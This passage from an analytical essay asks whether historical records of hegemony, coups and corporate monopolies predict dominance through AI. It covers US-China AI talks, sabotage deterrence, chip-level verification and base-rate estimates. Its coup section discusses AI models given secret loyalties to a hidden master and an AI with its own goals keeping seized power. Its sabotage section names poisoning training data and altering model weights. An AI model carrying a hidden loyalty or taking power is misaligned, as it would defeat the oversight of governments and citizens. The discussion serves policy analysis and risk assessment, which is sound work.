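China's control of critical minerals is harder to classify as balancing. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures after the November chip rule, and that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire. Chipmakers use some of these materials. Withholding them to slow American AI would be balancing, but China's conduct so far has been closer to ordinary bargaining, in which it threatens to withhold them to get better trade terms.

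### The US–China talks

At the end of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to talk regularly about AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry gave a similar account, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

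The channel was not yet working by mid-November, and VOA reports that the governments still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Deciding what to report is one difficulty. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. He adds that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, doubts that the rivals can agree on much more, because the United States is ahead and China is close enough to think it can catch up.

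Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the military agreement appears in no written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even if both countries complied, the agreement would not limit how far ahead either could get in AI.

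### Sabotage as deterrence

Diplomats may need months to form a coalition, but a single government could attack a rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of such an attack already deters states from trying to dominate the world through AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which a nuclear attack on another power would lead to the attacker's own ruin.

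They expect a threatened state to start with the least drastic measures and escalate if those fail:

1. Its spies learn what the rival project is doing.
2. Its hackers or agents secretly corrupt training data, alter the model's weights or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. It openly uses cyberattacks to disable the project's data centres or power supply.
4. It destroys data centres or power plants with missiles.
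5. It threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think the fourth step would probably be unnecessary, because AI projects are easy to disrupt. They say an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A state could build its data centres underground, but construction might take three to five times as long, costs could reach several hundred billion dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

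For this kind of deterrence to work, rivals must be able to tell a data centre used in a bid for dominance from one that answers customers' questions. The most important sign would be what the paper calls an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, over and over. Rivals must also act before the project is nearly finished, since the resulting AI might be able to defend itself or help its owner strike back.

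How much time rivals have depends on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose the last stage of a project would take two years at today's pace, and a rival needs three months to notice it, two to decide what to do and one to carry out an attack. If AI makes research three times faster, the stage lasts eight months and the rival has two months to spare. If AI makes it six times faster, the stage lasts four months and the attack comes too late. A government could prepare its attack in advance, but that would not help it notice the project sooner.

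An advantage of MAIM over a traditional coalition is that any one capable rival could stop the project, so there is less need for several governments to share the work. Like the single strong army in the earlier example about joining a war, a state that would suffer badly under the leader's dominance might attack even if everyone else stayed out, though it would then face the retaliation alone.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that intelligence agencies could miss a real breakthrough, which would let a leader pull ahead unchecked, or mistake ordinary progress for one, which could start a needless conflict. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, questioned the comparison between mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence. Under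 mutual assured destruction, a country suffers retaliation after it attacks, whereas under MAIM it is attacked for developing advanced AI, before it has harmed anyone, and both sides have a reason to strike early.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfectly clear red lines, as it has in other disputes, and that governments can make the lines clearer by talking to each other. They also thought the alternatives were worse, particularly an open race for superintelligence. Their reply is persuasive about red lines but less so about speed, because a government that isn't sure what it is seeing will take longer to decide.

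The history of preventive sabotage is not very encouraging for MAIM. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Iraq pursued a larger programme in secret. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them. These attacks may have delayed the two programmes, but neither attack ended one for good. A short delay could matter more in AI, where a follower only months behind might use it to catch up.

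Sabotage could also favour the leader. The country with the best AI will probably have the best automated hackers, and could use them to protect its own project while damaging the follower's. MAIM depends on both sides staying vulnerable. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that they formally agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. But a leader that expected to win would have little reason to sign such an agreement.

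### Nuclear weapons

No state before 1945 could destroy its conqueror's cities after losing on the battlefield. A country can now do this if it has a secure retaliatory force, meaning that enough of its nuclear weapons would remain usable after the strongest possible first attack, usually because some are on submarines or mobile launchers. With such a force, Zhao could have lost its army to Qin in 260 BCE and still made an invasion too dangerous.

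An attacker would need a near-perfect success rate against each of the defender's weapons to escape retaliation. Suppose the defender has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 98 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, four would survive, and the chance that none survive is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 200, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95 percent against each. The requirement would be stricter against China, which had roughly 600 warheads in 2025.

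That calculation assumes that each weapon survives or fails independently, which AI might make untrue. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a possible "transparent ocean", in which new sensors and analysis reveal every submarine. AI might also locate all the mobile launchers, run a missile defence good enough to stop the surviving missiles, or deceive commanders about what is happening. One breakthrough could expose a large part of the force at once. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), before today's AI, that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy.

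Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), are more doubtful that AI could let a leader disarm a nuclear rival. Physics limits how well any sensor can find a quiet submarine in a large ocean, and the defender can respond with decoys, better concealment or more weapons. The attacker would also have to build sensors and interceptors in large numbers, which takes much longer than improving software. It could never rehearse the whole attack, so it would have to trust its AI's prediction that everything would work the first time. The defender might also fire as soon as it detected incoming missiles.

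The sceptics have the better case for the next few years, because most of the threats require a lot of new equipment. Their case is weaker after a long period of very fast progress, when AI might have designed and built that equipment. A nuclear power may also fear for its weapons well before they are vulnerable. It could respond by giving local commanders authority to fire, which would make an accidental war more likely.

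Even a completely secure nuclear force does not prevent every kind of dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term "subnuclear dominance" for an advantage that lets a state subdue others without overcoming their nuclear weapons, for example by disabling their power grids with cyberattacks. A government might not risk its own destruction over a damaged data centre or a lost export market. Its missiles also would not help against a faction that had taken over the government from within. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and others, such as Japan and Germany, rely on American ones, which offer little protection if the United States is the country they need to resist.

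### Vetoes over computing power

If sabotage is dangerous because rivals must guess what is happening in each other's data centres, chips that can show how they are being used might work better. *Part III* of a study for the British research agency ARIA (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor, which could prove how the chip was being used or stop it from breaking agreed rules. *Superintelligence Strategy* briefly suggests similar "joint off-switches" that several states would control together.

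The United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding a way to control the security processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make its own version, and every device would contain both. The two processors would do the same calculations, and the device would lock if their answers differed. The mechanism that compares the answers would also need protection, perhaps inside several nested cases, each made by a different bloc. Doubling the security parts might raise their cost from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's cost.

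Each bloc could then effectively veto uses of the other's chips that broke the agreement, so neither could secretly give itself permission to train a forbidden model. A smaller country could trust the device as long as it thought the two blocs weren't conspiring. But if either bloc could stop the other's chips for any reason, it might do so during an unrelated crisis, when hospitals and banks depended on them. The rules would therefore have to let ordinary services continue during a disagreement.

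Inspectors would have to watch the factories too. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors take apart one device in every thousand. If they test a fraction p of all devices and n devices are compromised, the chance of finding at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 compromised devices, that chance is 63 percent. With only one, it is 0.1 percent, and one may be enough to steal a model. These inspections are therefore better at preventing a secret training programme, which needs many chips, than at stopping theft.

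The larger obstacle is political. Countries already own many chips without these features and would have to register or retire them. The United States would also have to accept limits while it was ahead. It might do so if it feared losing control of its own AI or expected China to catch up, but letting Chinese engineers help design the locks on American chips would go far beyond the unwritten agreement in Shenzhen.

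### Which conditions carry over?

Of the historical patterns, the political obstacles to balancing apply best to AI. Governments disagree about whom to fear, and many prefer a deal with the leader to the burden of resisting it. The leader can still reward them one at a time. Rivals can also still copy the leader, and China is the serious imitator, but nobody knows whether it could keep up if AI began to do most of the research.

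Other conditions favor an AI leader more than they favored past conquerors. Distance and water protected Greece and Britain, but they offer little protection against software. An AI leader should also find its gains easier to hold than an empire's provinces. Qin's opponents outweighed it for most of its rise, whereas on Segal's figures the United States has far more AI computing power than everyone else combined. The rest of the world still has a far larger total economic output than the United States, which would help it more in a slow contest than in a fast one.

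Nuclear weapons, by contrast, may let a country that has lost the race stay independent. A historical rate that includes conquests such as Qin's is probably too high for the conquest of a nuclear power, as long as its weapons remain secure. The same rate may be too low for domination by other means, and we can't learn from the record before 1945 how often a leader would find those means sufficient.

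## Do the records of coups and monopolies apply to AI?

Soldiers and politicians have tried to seize their own governments about 500 times since 1950, so there are far more coup attempts to study than hegemonies. Economists have also tracked how thousands of leading firms fared. Both records matter for AI because a small group might use AI to capture a state, or a company might use it to capture a market, without first dominating any other country.

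### Five hundred attempts

Powell and Thyne published the most widely used list of coups in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) and have updated it ever since. They define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting chief executive. A coup succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The 1991 attempt by Soviet officials, who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, therefore counts as a failed coup. The fall of the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin in 1979 doesn't count as a coup, because the Tanzanian army overthrew him.

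Powell and Thyne merged duplicate entries from 14 earlier datasets into a list of 1,259 alleged coups, then rejected about 64 percent of them. They could not confirm that 171 had happened. Another 167 involved no open challenge to the government and were mostly plots and rumours, which governments sometimes invent to justify repression. They also left out 52 "self-coups", in which a sitting leader seizes powers that the constitution denies him.

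By October 2023 the list held 492 attempts, of which 245 had succeeded, according to VOA's *By The Numbers*. Soldiers have since taken power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and failed to do so in Benin, so the total is probably close to 500, though the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) still gives it as "more than 490". Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger in August 2026 and warned that substantial revisions were coming.

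The success rate of coups depends on what counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, another dataset that starts in 1945, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Plotters succeeded in 54 percent of cases if we exclude the conspiracies and 41 percent if we include them.

*Coups and regimes*, a dissertation that uses Powell and Thyne's data, compares 491 coup attempts with more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year). That is about a 4 percent chance of an attempt per country-year. Half of the attempts succeeded, so a country picked at random had roughly a 2 percent chance of losing its government to a coup in any one year.

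Coups have become rarer since the Cold War. There have been between six and seven attempts a year on average since 1950, but the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* counts only four or five a year after 2010, even though the world now has more than twice as many countries as in 1950. But Africa had 14 attempts between 2020 and October 2023, nearly as many as in the whole previous decade. VOA reports that coups have also become more likely to succeed, but its figures by decade add up to exactly the African total, so they can't show a worldwide trend. The recent African success rate is also based on only 14 attempts, nine of which succeeded.

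### Rich democracies

Powell told VOA that coups increasingly happen only in the world's poorest countries. The political scientist Adam Przeworski found a similar pattern for the collapse of democracies by any means. In *Democracy as an Equilibrium* (2005), he reported that about 70 democracies collapsed in poorer countries, while 35 democracies with incomes above Argentina's 1975 level lasted a combined 1,000 years without a collapse.

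If something has not happened in n independent trials, the upper limit on its rate is roughly 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. For 1,000 country-years without a case, that is 0.3 percent a year, or about 3 percent a decade. The real limit should be somewhat higher, because successive years in one country aren't independent. Thailand, where the army overthrew elected governments in 2006 and 2014, may also be an exception, depending on how one adjusts its income for prices.

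The rate for rich democracies is therefore less than a sixth of the worldwide rate, and it is the better starting point for a forecast about the United States. It also includes cases in which an elected leader dismantles the democracy. Powell and Thyne's list of coups would not include these cases, which may be the most likely kind of seizure in a country whose army stays out of politics.

### Singh's coordination game

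In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why small groups of soldiers can sometimes take over large countries. He interviewed people involved in Ghana's coups and analysed coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. He argues that a coup is a coordination game in which each officer tries to guess what the others will do, because most officers want above all to avoid fighting other soldiers and ending up on the losing side. In his account, the outcome seldom depends on which side is stronger or whom the officers would like to govern.

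Suppose an officer expects to lose 100 units of well-being if he joins a coup that fails, because the government will execute him, and 20 if he stays loyal and the coup succeeds, because the new rulers will dismiss him. He loses nothing if he sides with the winner. If p is the chance that the coup succeeds, he loses 100(1 − p) on average by joining and 20p by staying loyal, so he should join only if p is above 83 percent. But p depends on what other officers decide, and they are making the same calculation, so if the plotters can convince everyone that they have already won, they probably will win.

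That is why plotters try to seize the broadcasting station. In the Niger attempt of August 2026, soldiers attacked the state television station as well as the presidential palace and an airbase, according to Janes' *Attempted coup in Niger very likely expands division between army and government* (2026). The Soviet plotters of 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, so they should have won easily if military strength decided coups. But the evening news showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank, and they looked nervous at their own press conference. Army units hesitated, and some changed sides.

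Singh found that senior generals succeeded in about two thirds of their coup attempts, and the lowest ranks in under a third. A general can summon other commanders and claim to speak for the whole army, whereas a sergeant has to persuade them some other way, such as through a radio announcement.

Coordination also makes the 50 percent success rate misleading. People who expect to fail usually don't try, so the rate describes plots whose leaders thought they had a good chance. It doesn't measure how often a randomly chosen group of officers would succeed.

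### What AI could replace

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove the need to win all these people over. They describe three dangers:

- A head of state could order AI systems that obey him personally and not the law.
- Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they behave normally until the moment they help their real master.
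- A few people could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

80,000 Hours adds that a group with a large lead in hacking might take over someone else's military AI systems or switch them off.

Cooperation is hard to get partly because every person who joins a plot might expose it. Suppose a plotter must recruit 20 people and each has a 90 percent chance of agreeing and keeping quiet. The chance that all 20 do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If AI can do the work of 17 of them, the plotter needs only three people and the chance rises to about 73 percent.

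Soldiers can also refuse orders after a coup has begun. When four retired French generals seized Algiers in April 1961, President de Gaulle appealed to the troops on the radio, and many conscripts who heard him stopped obeying their officers. The revolt collapsed within days. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament building. The soldiers moved slowly and did not drag the members out, and within three hours 190 members had voted to end martial law. Yoon's attempt is the most relevant recent case for a rich democracy, but Powell and Thyne's definition excludes it because he already held office.

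Machines that obeyed the president would have cleared the Korean parliament before it could vote against him. A constitution can give parliament the right to overrule a president, but members can use that right only if soldiers let them into the building. The low rate of coups in rich democracies therefore depends partly on people's reluctance to take part in them, even where a legislature or court seems to make the final decision.

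AI could also make a coup harder. Human soldiers decide separately whether to obey, so a plotter who fails with one unit may succeed with the next. Copies of the same model will tend to respond alike, so if its developer has trained it reliably to refuse illegal orders, every unit that runs on it will refuse. But every copy would also share any hidden loyalty. A government that bought models from several developers would be less likely to lose all its forces at once, though it would have more models to check.

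### What would still stand in the way

A coup also needs the cooperation of civilians. In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money and workers began a general strike. He gave up after four days. A government that most people consider illegitimate needs enormous force to keep trains and tax offices running. AI would weaken this protection against coups only once it could do most of the work of soldiers, officials and other workers, which is a much larger change than automating a few battalions.

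Foreign disapproval offers less protection. Powell told VOA that other governments generally recognised whoever held the capital during the Cold War, and have become less tolerant of coups since. But after Niger's 2023 coup, West African states imposed sanctions and threatened to invade, and the junta kept power anyway. The Council on Foreign Relations says coup leaders can now turn to Russia or China when the United States cuts them off.

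Rival institutions would still matter if they had comparable AI of their own. An army that used one company's systems could not easily overpower a navy, a police force and regional governments that used others. Investigators might also detect a plot early, because giving a model a hidden loyalty means changing its training, which can leave records. However, finding such a loyalty by testing the finished model takes skilled people with equally good tools. If one developer were far ahead, perhaps only its own staff could do it.

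The simplest objection to the argument is that armed forces still consist mostly of people. A drone that can fly itself to a target is far less capable than a machine that could occupy a ministry, guard prisoners and tell officials from other staff. Armies will also have good reasons to test such machines slowly, since a faulty one could kill its own side. But 80,000 Hours warns that fear of a foreign enemy could make armies rush. It also points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when the plotters persuaded other forces to stay out. A plotter might need to automate only that many, and could then rely on the rest of the army to conclude that resistance was pointless.

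AI could affect that conclusion long before robots replace soldiers. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that AI already strengthens propaganda and false information in coups. In January 2019, soldiers in Gabon tried to seize power a week after the release of a strange-looking video of President Ali Bongo, who was recovering from a stroke. Some opponents called the video an AI fake, though nobody proved it. Plotters could use convincing fakes to announce that generals had surrendered when they had not. Fakes could also make officers distrust every announcement, including the plotters' own, making it harder for both sides to coordinate.

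Using AI to seize power is also dangerous for the plotters. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* points out that they have to trust the AI and can't easily have people supervise it at the same time. If the AI had goals of its own, it might keep the power. This might deter a cautious general, but a reckless one could cause an AI takeover, which the records of human coups don't cover.

These points suggest that the historical rate for rich democracies should remain a good guide while their armies and civil services consist mainly of people. It would be a much weaker guide to a country that had automated both, because nobody knows how much of the low rate came from soldiers' refusals and how much from voters, courts and habit.

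### How long leading firms stay on top

The record of business dominance is larger still, but it is harder to summarise because "dominant" can mean anything from a 30 percent share of a market to all of it. In a study published in 2000, the marketing scholar Peter Golder found that of the leading brands in 100 American product categories listed in a 1923 survey, only 23 still led in 1997. If the chance of losing the lead was the same every year, it was about 2 percent, and half of the brands would have lost the lead within 35 years.

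Much larger leads have also eroded. US Steel made about two thirds of American steel when J. P. Morgan assembled it in 1901, but roughly a third by the mid-1930s, even though the Supreme Court had refused to break it up. Standard Oil refined around 90 percent of American oil in the 1890s, and its share had already fallen to about 64 percent when the Court broke it up in 1911. But AT&T, protected by laws and technical standards, dominated American telephone service for some seventy years under government regulation. Google has handled about 90 percent of searches for well over a decade, helped by its huge volume of user data and by paying to be the default search engine on phones.

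A market can stay concentrated even when its leader changes. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) found that the largest 1 percent of American corporations held about 70 percent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 percent in the 2010s, though many of the top firms had changed by then. The relevant measure is how long leaders last if the concern is one particular company, and the leaders' combined share if the concern is a small elite.

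### The market for AI

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra describe fierce competition among the leading developers of large AI models but expect economies of scale to push the market towards concentration. Training a model is expensive, but serving one more customer costs little. If two companies each spend $1 billion on training, the one with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while the one with 10 million has to recover $100. The larger company can charge less, attract more customers and afford a better model next time.

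Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could tip, meaning that an early lead could reinforce itself until one company held nearly the whole market. AI that speeds up its owner's research would have this effect if competitors could not get anything similar. They also worry about vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production. Google, for instance, designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and sells products that use them. Such a company could deny competitors something they need or charge them more for it.

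The market for language models has so far been concentrated, but no company has had a secure lead. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI received half of what businesses spent on access to language models in 2023. By late 2025, it estimated Anthropic's share at 40 percent, OpenAI's at 27 and Google's at 21. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which is a reason for caution about its figures. Antitrust officials measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. These three companies alone give 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770, well above the threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 American guidelines. The best models are quickly overtaken, so the market leader will probably change again.

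The suppliers of AI companies have been harder to displace. By most estimates, Nvidia had at least 80 percent of the market for AI chips in 2024 and 2025, and ASML is the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A forecast based on turnover among leading chatbots would therefore underestimate how long a company can dominate other parts of the industry.

### From market share to political power

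Even ASML can't choose its customers freely. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept it from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019. A company relies on courts and police it doesn't control to protect its property and enforce its contracts, and the government that controls them can also reach its factories and staff.

Companies have had more success against weak governments abroad. In 1954 the United States helped overthrow Guatemala's president, Jacobo Árbenz, who had taken land from the American banana company United Fruit. The company had lobbied hard against him. Days after he fell, the US Justice Department sued United Fruit for monopolising the banana trade, and the company later had to give up part of its business.

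80,000 Hours suggests a different way for companies to gain political power. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes and few citizens had jobs, the government would have less reason to serve its citizens and more reason to please the companies. The history of oil gives some support to the claim about citizens, since several governments that depend on oil revenue largely ignore voters. But it counts against the claim about companies, because dependence on oil gave Saudi Arabia and Venezuela a strong reason to take control of the companies that produced it. Saudi Arabia got most of its income from the oil company Aramco and had bought it out completely by 1980, and Venezuela nationalised its oil industry in 1976.

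There is also no precedent among monopolies for a company that outgrows the whole world economy, a possibility that Davidson considers. 80,000 Hours notes that no company today earns even 1 percent of world output.

An AI company's models could help run an army, whereas Aramco only supplied fuel for the Saudi army's trucks. If a government ran its army and ministries on a single developer's models, the developer might be able to build a secret loyalty into them, and the government would have no equally good model to check them with. Market dominance would then make a coup easier. Past monopolies offer hardly any evidence about how often this would happen, because their products couldn't carry out orders.

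### How the records compare with hegemony

| | Hegemony | Coups | Market dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | A few state systems, some of which shared a history | About 500 attempts since 1950, though one coup often leads to another | Thousands of firms and markets |
| Clarity of outcome | Low, because scholars disagree about control and about where a system ends | High for who holds office after seven days, but plots and self-coups are missing | High for market share, once people agree on what the market is |
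| Causes likely to persist with AI | Disagreement among rivals and the leader's ability to buy them off | Officers' expectations, legitimacy and rival institutions, for as long as people do the work | Economies of scale and leads that feed on themselves |
| Main difference with AI | Much faster change, and gains that need no garrisons | Machines could replace people who might refuse | A product that might act on its maker's orders |

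The large number of recorded coup attempts is much less useful for estimating the risk in a rich democracy. Africa and Latin America account for 366 of the 492 attempts in VOA's breakdown, and Europe for only 17. In a separate dataset that Timoneda cites, nearly three quarters of all attempts since 1946 took place in dictatorships. The African cases are also less independent than they look. Mali had four attempts in about a decade after twenty years with none, and Powell thinks a first coup can set off others by creating rivalries within the army. Another coup in the Sahel would barely change a sensible estimate for the United States.

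## What probability can be drawn from the historical record?

Estimates from the historical record put the chance that one state will come to dominate its system in the next 25 years between 0.5 and 31 percent. Most of that spread comes from which past cases we count.

### Time under hegemony and the chance of one forming

As the Chinese snapshots showed, the share of time a system spent under a hegemon is not the chance that a new hegemony will form. A system that spent half its history under a hegemon might have had many short hegemonies or a few long ones.

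Let h be the chance per decade that a hegemony forms when there isn't one, and r the chance per decade that an existing hegemony ends. In the long run, hegemonies must form as often as they end. If s is the share of time under hegemony, then:

(1 − s) × h = s × r, so s = h / (h + r)

If s is one half, h and r are equal. The table uses illustrative numbers to compare two systems that each spend half their time under a hegemon.

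| Average length of a hegemony | r per decade | h per decade | Chance that one forms within three decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 decades | 5% | 5% | 14% |
| 5 decades | 20% | 20% | 49% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − h)³. The chance is more than three times as high in the second system, but a historian who knew only the share of time under hegemony could not tell the two systems apart. The book by Kaufman and colleagues includes a count of the decades various systems spent in each configuration. A count like that gives s, but to find h we also need the order of the configurations.

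Wilkinson prints all 116 codings of the Far Eastern system in order, so we can replace the invented numbers with real ones. He codes 23 of them (20 percent) as hegemony or empire. Eleven of the other 93 came just before a coding of hegemony or empire, which is a 12 percent chance per 25 years, or about 5 percent per decade. A hegemony or empire had a 50 percent chance of ending before the next coding (11 of 22, leaving out the last one, which has no successor). Putting these two rates into the formula gives a long-run share of 19 percent, close to the actual 20 percent.

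The chance that a hegemony would form within three decades was therefore about 14 percent. This happens to match the first row of the table, but these hegemonies lasted only about fifty years on average, and the system spent much less than half its time under them.

If we count unipolarity as dominance, one state was dominant in 57 of the 116 codings, or 49 percent. Dominance in this looser sense began after 13 of the other 59 codings, a rate of 22 percent per 25 years, or about 26 percent over three decades.

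These rates leave out short hegemonies that formed and ended between snapshots. If we allow for those and assume constant rates, the chance of hegemony or empire forming rises from 5 to about 7 percent per decade. But several of the 11 cases are a dynasty recovering its earlier position. The Manchus account for three of the 11, in 1700, 1800 and 1850. If we count each dynasty once, but count the Han twice because their rule was interrupted in the first century AD, only seven hegemonies formed.

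The rate also changed greatly over time. Between AD 175 and 1250, only one of 43 codings without a hegemon came just before a hegemony or empire, a rate of about 2 percent per 25 years. Between 1275 and 1825, five of 17 did, a rate of 29 percent per 25 years. The average of 12 percent therefore describes neither period well.

### Estimates from different reference classes

In some of the classes we might use, no hegemony ever formed. A simple frequency would then be zero, which is too confident when the record is short. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that avoids this. If something happened in k of n trials, his estimate for the next trial is:

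(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The table applies it to several classes, treating each 25-year period as one trial.

| Reference class | Periods without a hegemon | Hegemonies formed | Estimate for the next 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far Eastern system, 1025 BC–AD 1850 | 93 | 11 | 13% |
| The same, counting each dynasty once | 93 | 7 | 8% |
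| The same, only periods that began with one state far ahead | 34 | 10 | 31% |
| The same, only periods that began without one | 59 | 1 | 3% |
| Modern Europe, 1495–1945 | 18 | 0 | 5% |
| Modern Europe, if Napoleon's empire counts | 18 | 1 | 10% |
| The world as one system, since about 1914 | 4 | 0 | 17% |
| The nuclear era, since 1945 | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| Domination of the whole world, since about 3000 BC | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |

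Neither the nuclear era nor modern Europe produced a lasting hegemony, and the nuclear era has a higher estimate only because it has been shorter. With three trials, the estimate depends heavily on the imaginary success that Laplace's rule adds. Another standard rule adds half a success and half a failure, which lowers the estimate for the nuclear era from 20 to 13 percent but barely changes the 13 percent for the Far Eastern system. Kaufman and colleagues likewise call evidence from the present system inconclusive, because nobody knows what balance, if any, will exist in 20 or 50 years.

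The last row covers many periods, but nearly all of them had no worldwide system to dominate. Counting each Bronze Age period as a failed attempt makes world domination look rarer than the evidence supports.

The two rows for periods that began with and without one state far ahead may be the most useful in the table. In the Far Eastern record, hegemony nearly always came after unipolarity. Unipolarity was also the most common configuration in Wilkinson's data, and *The Far Eastern World Political System*, a separate study that divides the history into longer periods, found the same. So our estimate could change from 3 to 31 percent depending on whether the United States is still far ahead of every other state, which is disputed. But seven of the ten hegemonies in the row with the higher rate belong to the Han or the Manchus, who moved back and forth between unipolarity and empire, so the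 true gap between the two rates is probably smaller.

We could also count whole systems instead of periods. One state came to dominate in six of the seven systems in the case studies that Kaufman and colleagues collected, so Laplace's rule gives a 78 percent chance that one state comes to dominate a system. That figure has no time limit, so we can't use it as a probability for the next 25 years, and the editors' choice of periods may have made it too high. If we count bids instead, six failures in modern Europe give a 12.5 percent chance that the next bid succeeds, but this figure has no time limit either. Bids came only about once every 75 years, so the chance of a successful bid in any 25-year period would be about 4 percent, close to the 5 percent in the table.

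Wilkinson has coded other systems in the same way, so the list could be longer. In his article on the Near East, he mentions series for India from 550 BC to AD 1800, and for Mesopotamia and Egypt before 1500 BC.

### The reference-class problem

The next 25 years belong to all of these classes, because they follow 1945, follow 1914, and are part of the general history of state systems. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such classes the reference-class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek argues that it affects versions of all the main theories of probability, including the subjectivist view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. It is usually thought to affect only frequentism, which defines probability as how often something happens.

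A subjectivist might say she simply believes the chance of an AI hegemony is 10 percent. If we ask why, she will probably mention similar cases, and then she has to explain why she chose them. If she has no reason at all, it isn't clear why anyone should rely on her number. Hájek suggests treating all probabilities as conditional, so that we speak of the chance of a hegemony given that the system is unipolar, or given that its great powers have nuclear weapons. This removes the apparent contradiction between 3 and 31 percent, since the two figures are conditional on different things, but we still have to decide which one to act on.

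More data would help with some problems of this kind. An insurer with a million customers can group them by age, then by age and occupation, and see which grouping predicts claims better. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once. It argues that they can't solve it for a single case, and the rise of advanced AI is a single case.

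Averaging the classes is a common compromise. Giving equal weight to the Far Eastern system and modern Europe, for example, yields 9 percent. This is better than picking whichever class suits our argument, but we have no past AI transitions against which to check whether equal weights are right. The classes also overlap, since the nuclear era falls entirely within the history of the worldwide system, and including both would count the years since 1945 twice.

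People who prefer base rates to detailed arguments about AI often say they are taking the "outside view". Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, recommends dropping the phrase. It originally meant forecasting from a base rate, but he thought only about 20 percent of uses by 2021 involved a reference class. People also used it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, or feeling that an idea sounded too much like science fiction. He objects that people give these other methods the credibility of reference-class forecasting without similar evidence that they work.

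He also distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which can rest on fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, Wilkinson's sequence is a reasonable reference class for a forecast about premodern East Asia, but closer to an analogy for a forecast about AI.

One reader replied that the broader idea of an "outside view" had often improved his predictions, and that people misuse plenty of good concepts. Another thought the phrase still marked a real difference between looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms. Kokotajlo accepted that a milder version of his advice was sensible, but he stood by the stronger one. The milder version is enough here. Anyone who says that AI dominance is unlikely "on the outside view" should say which cases they counted.

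### How well do base rates predict?

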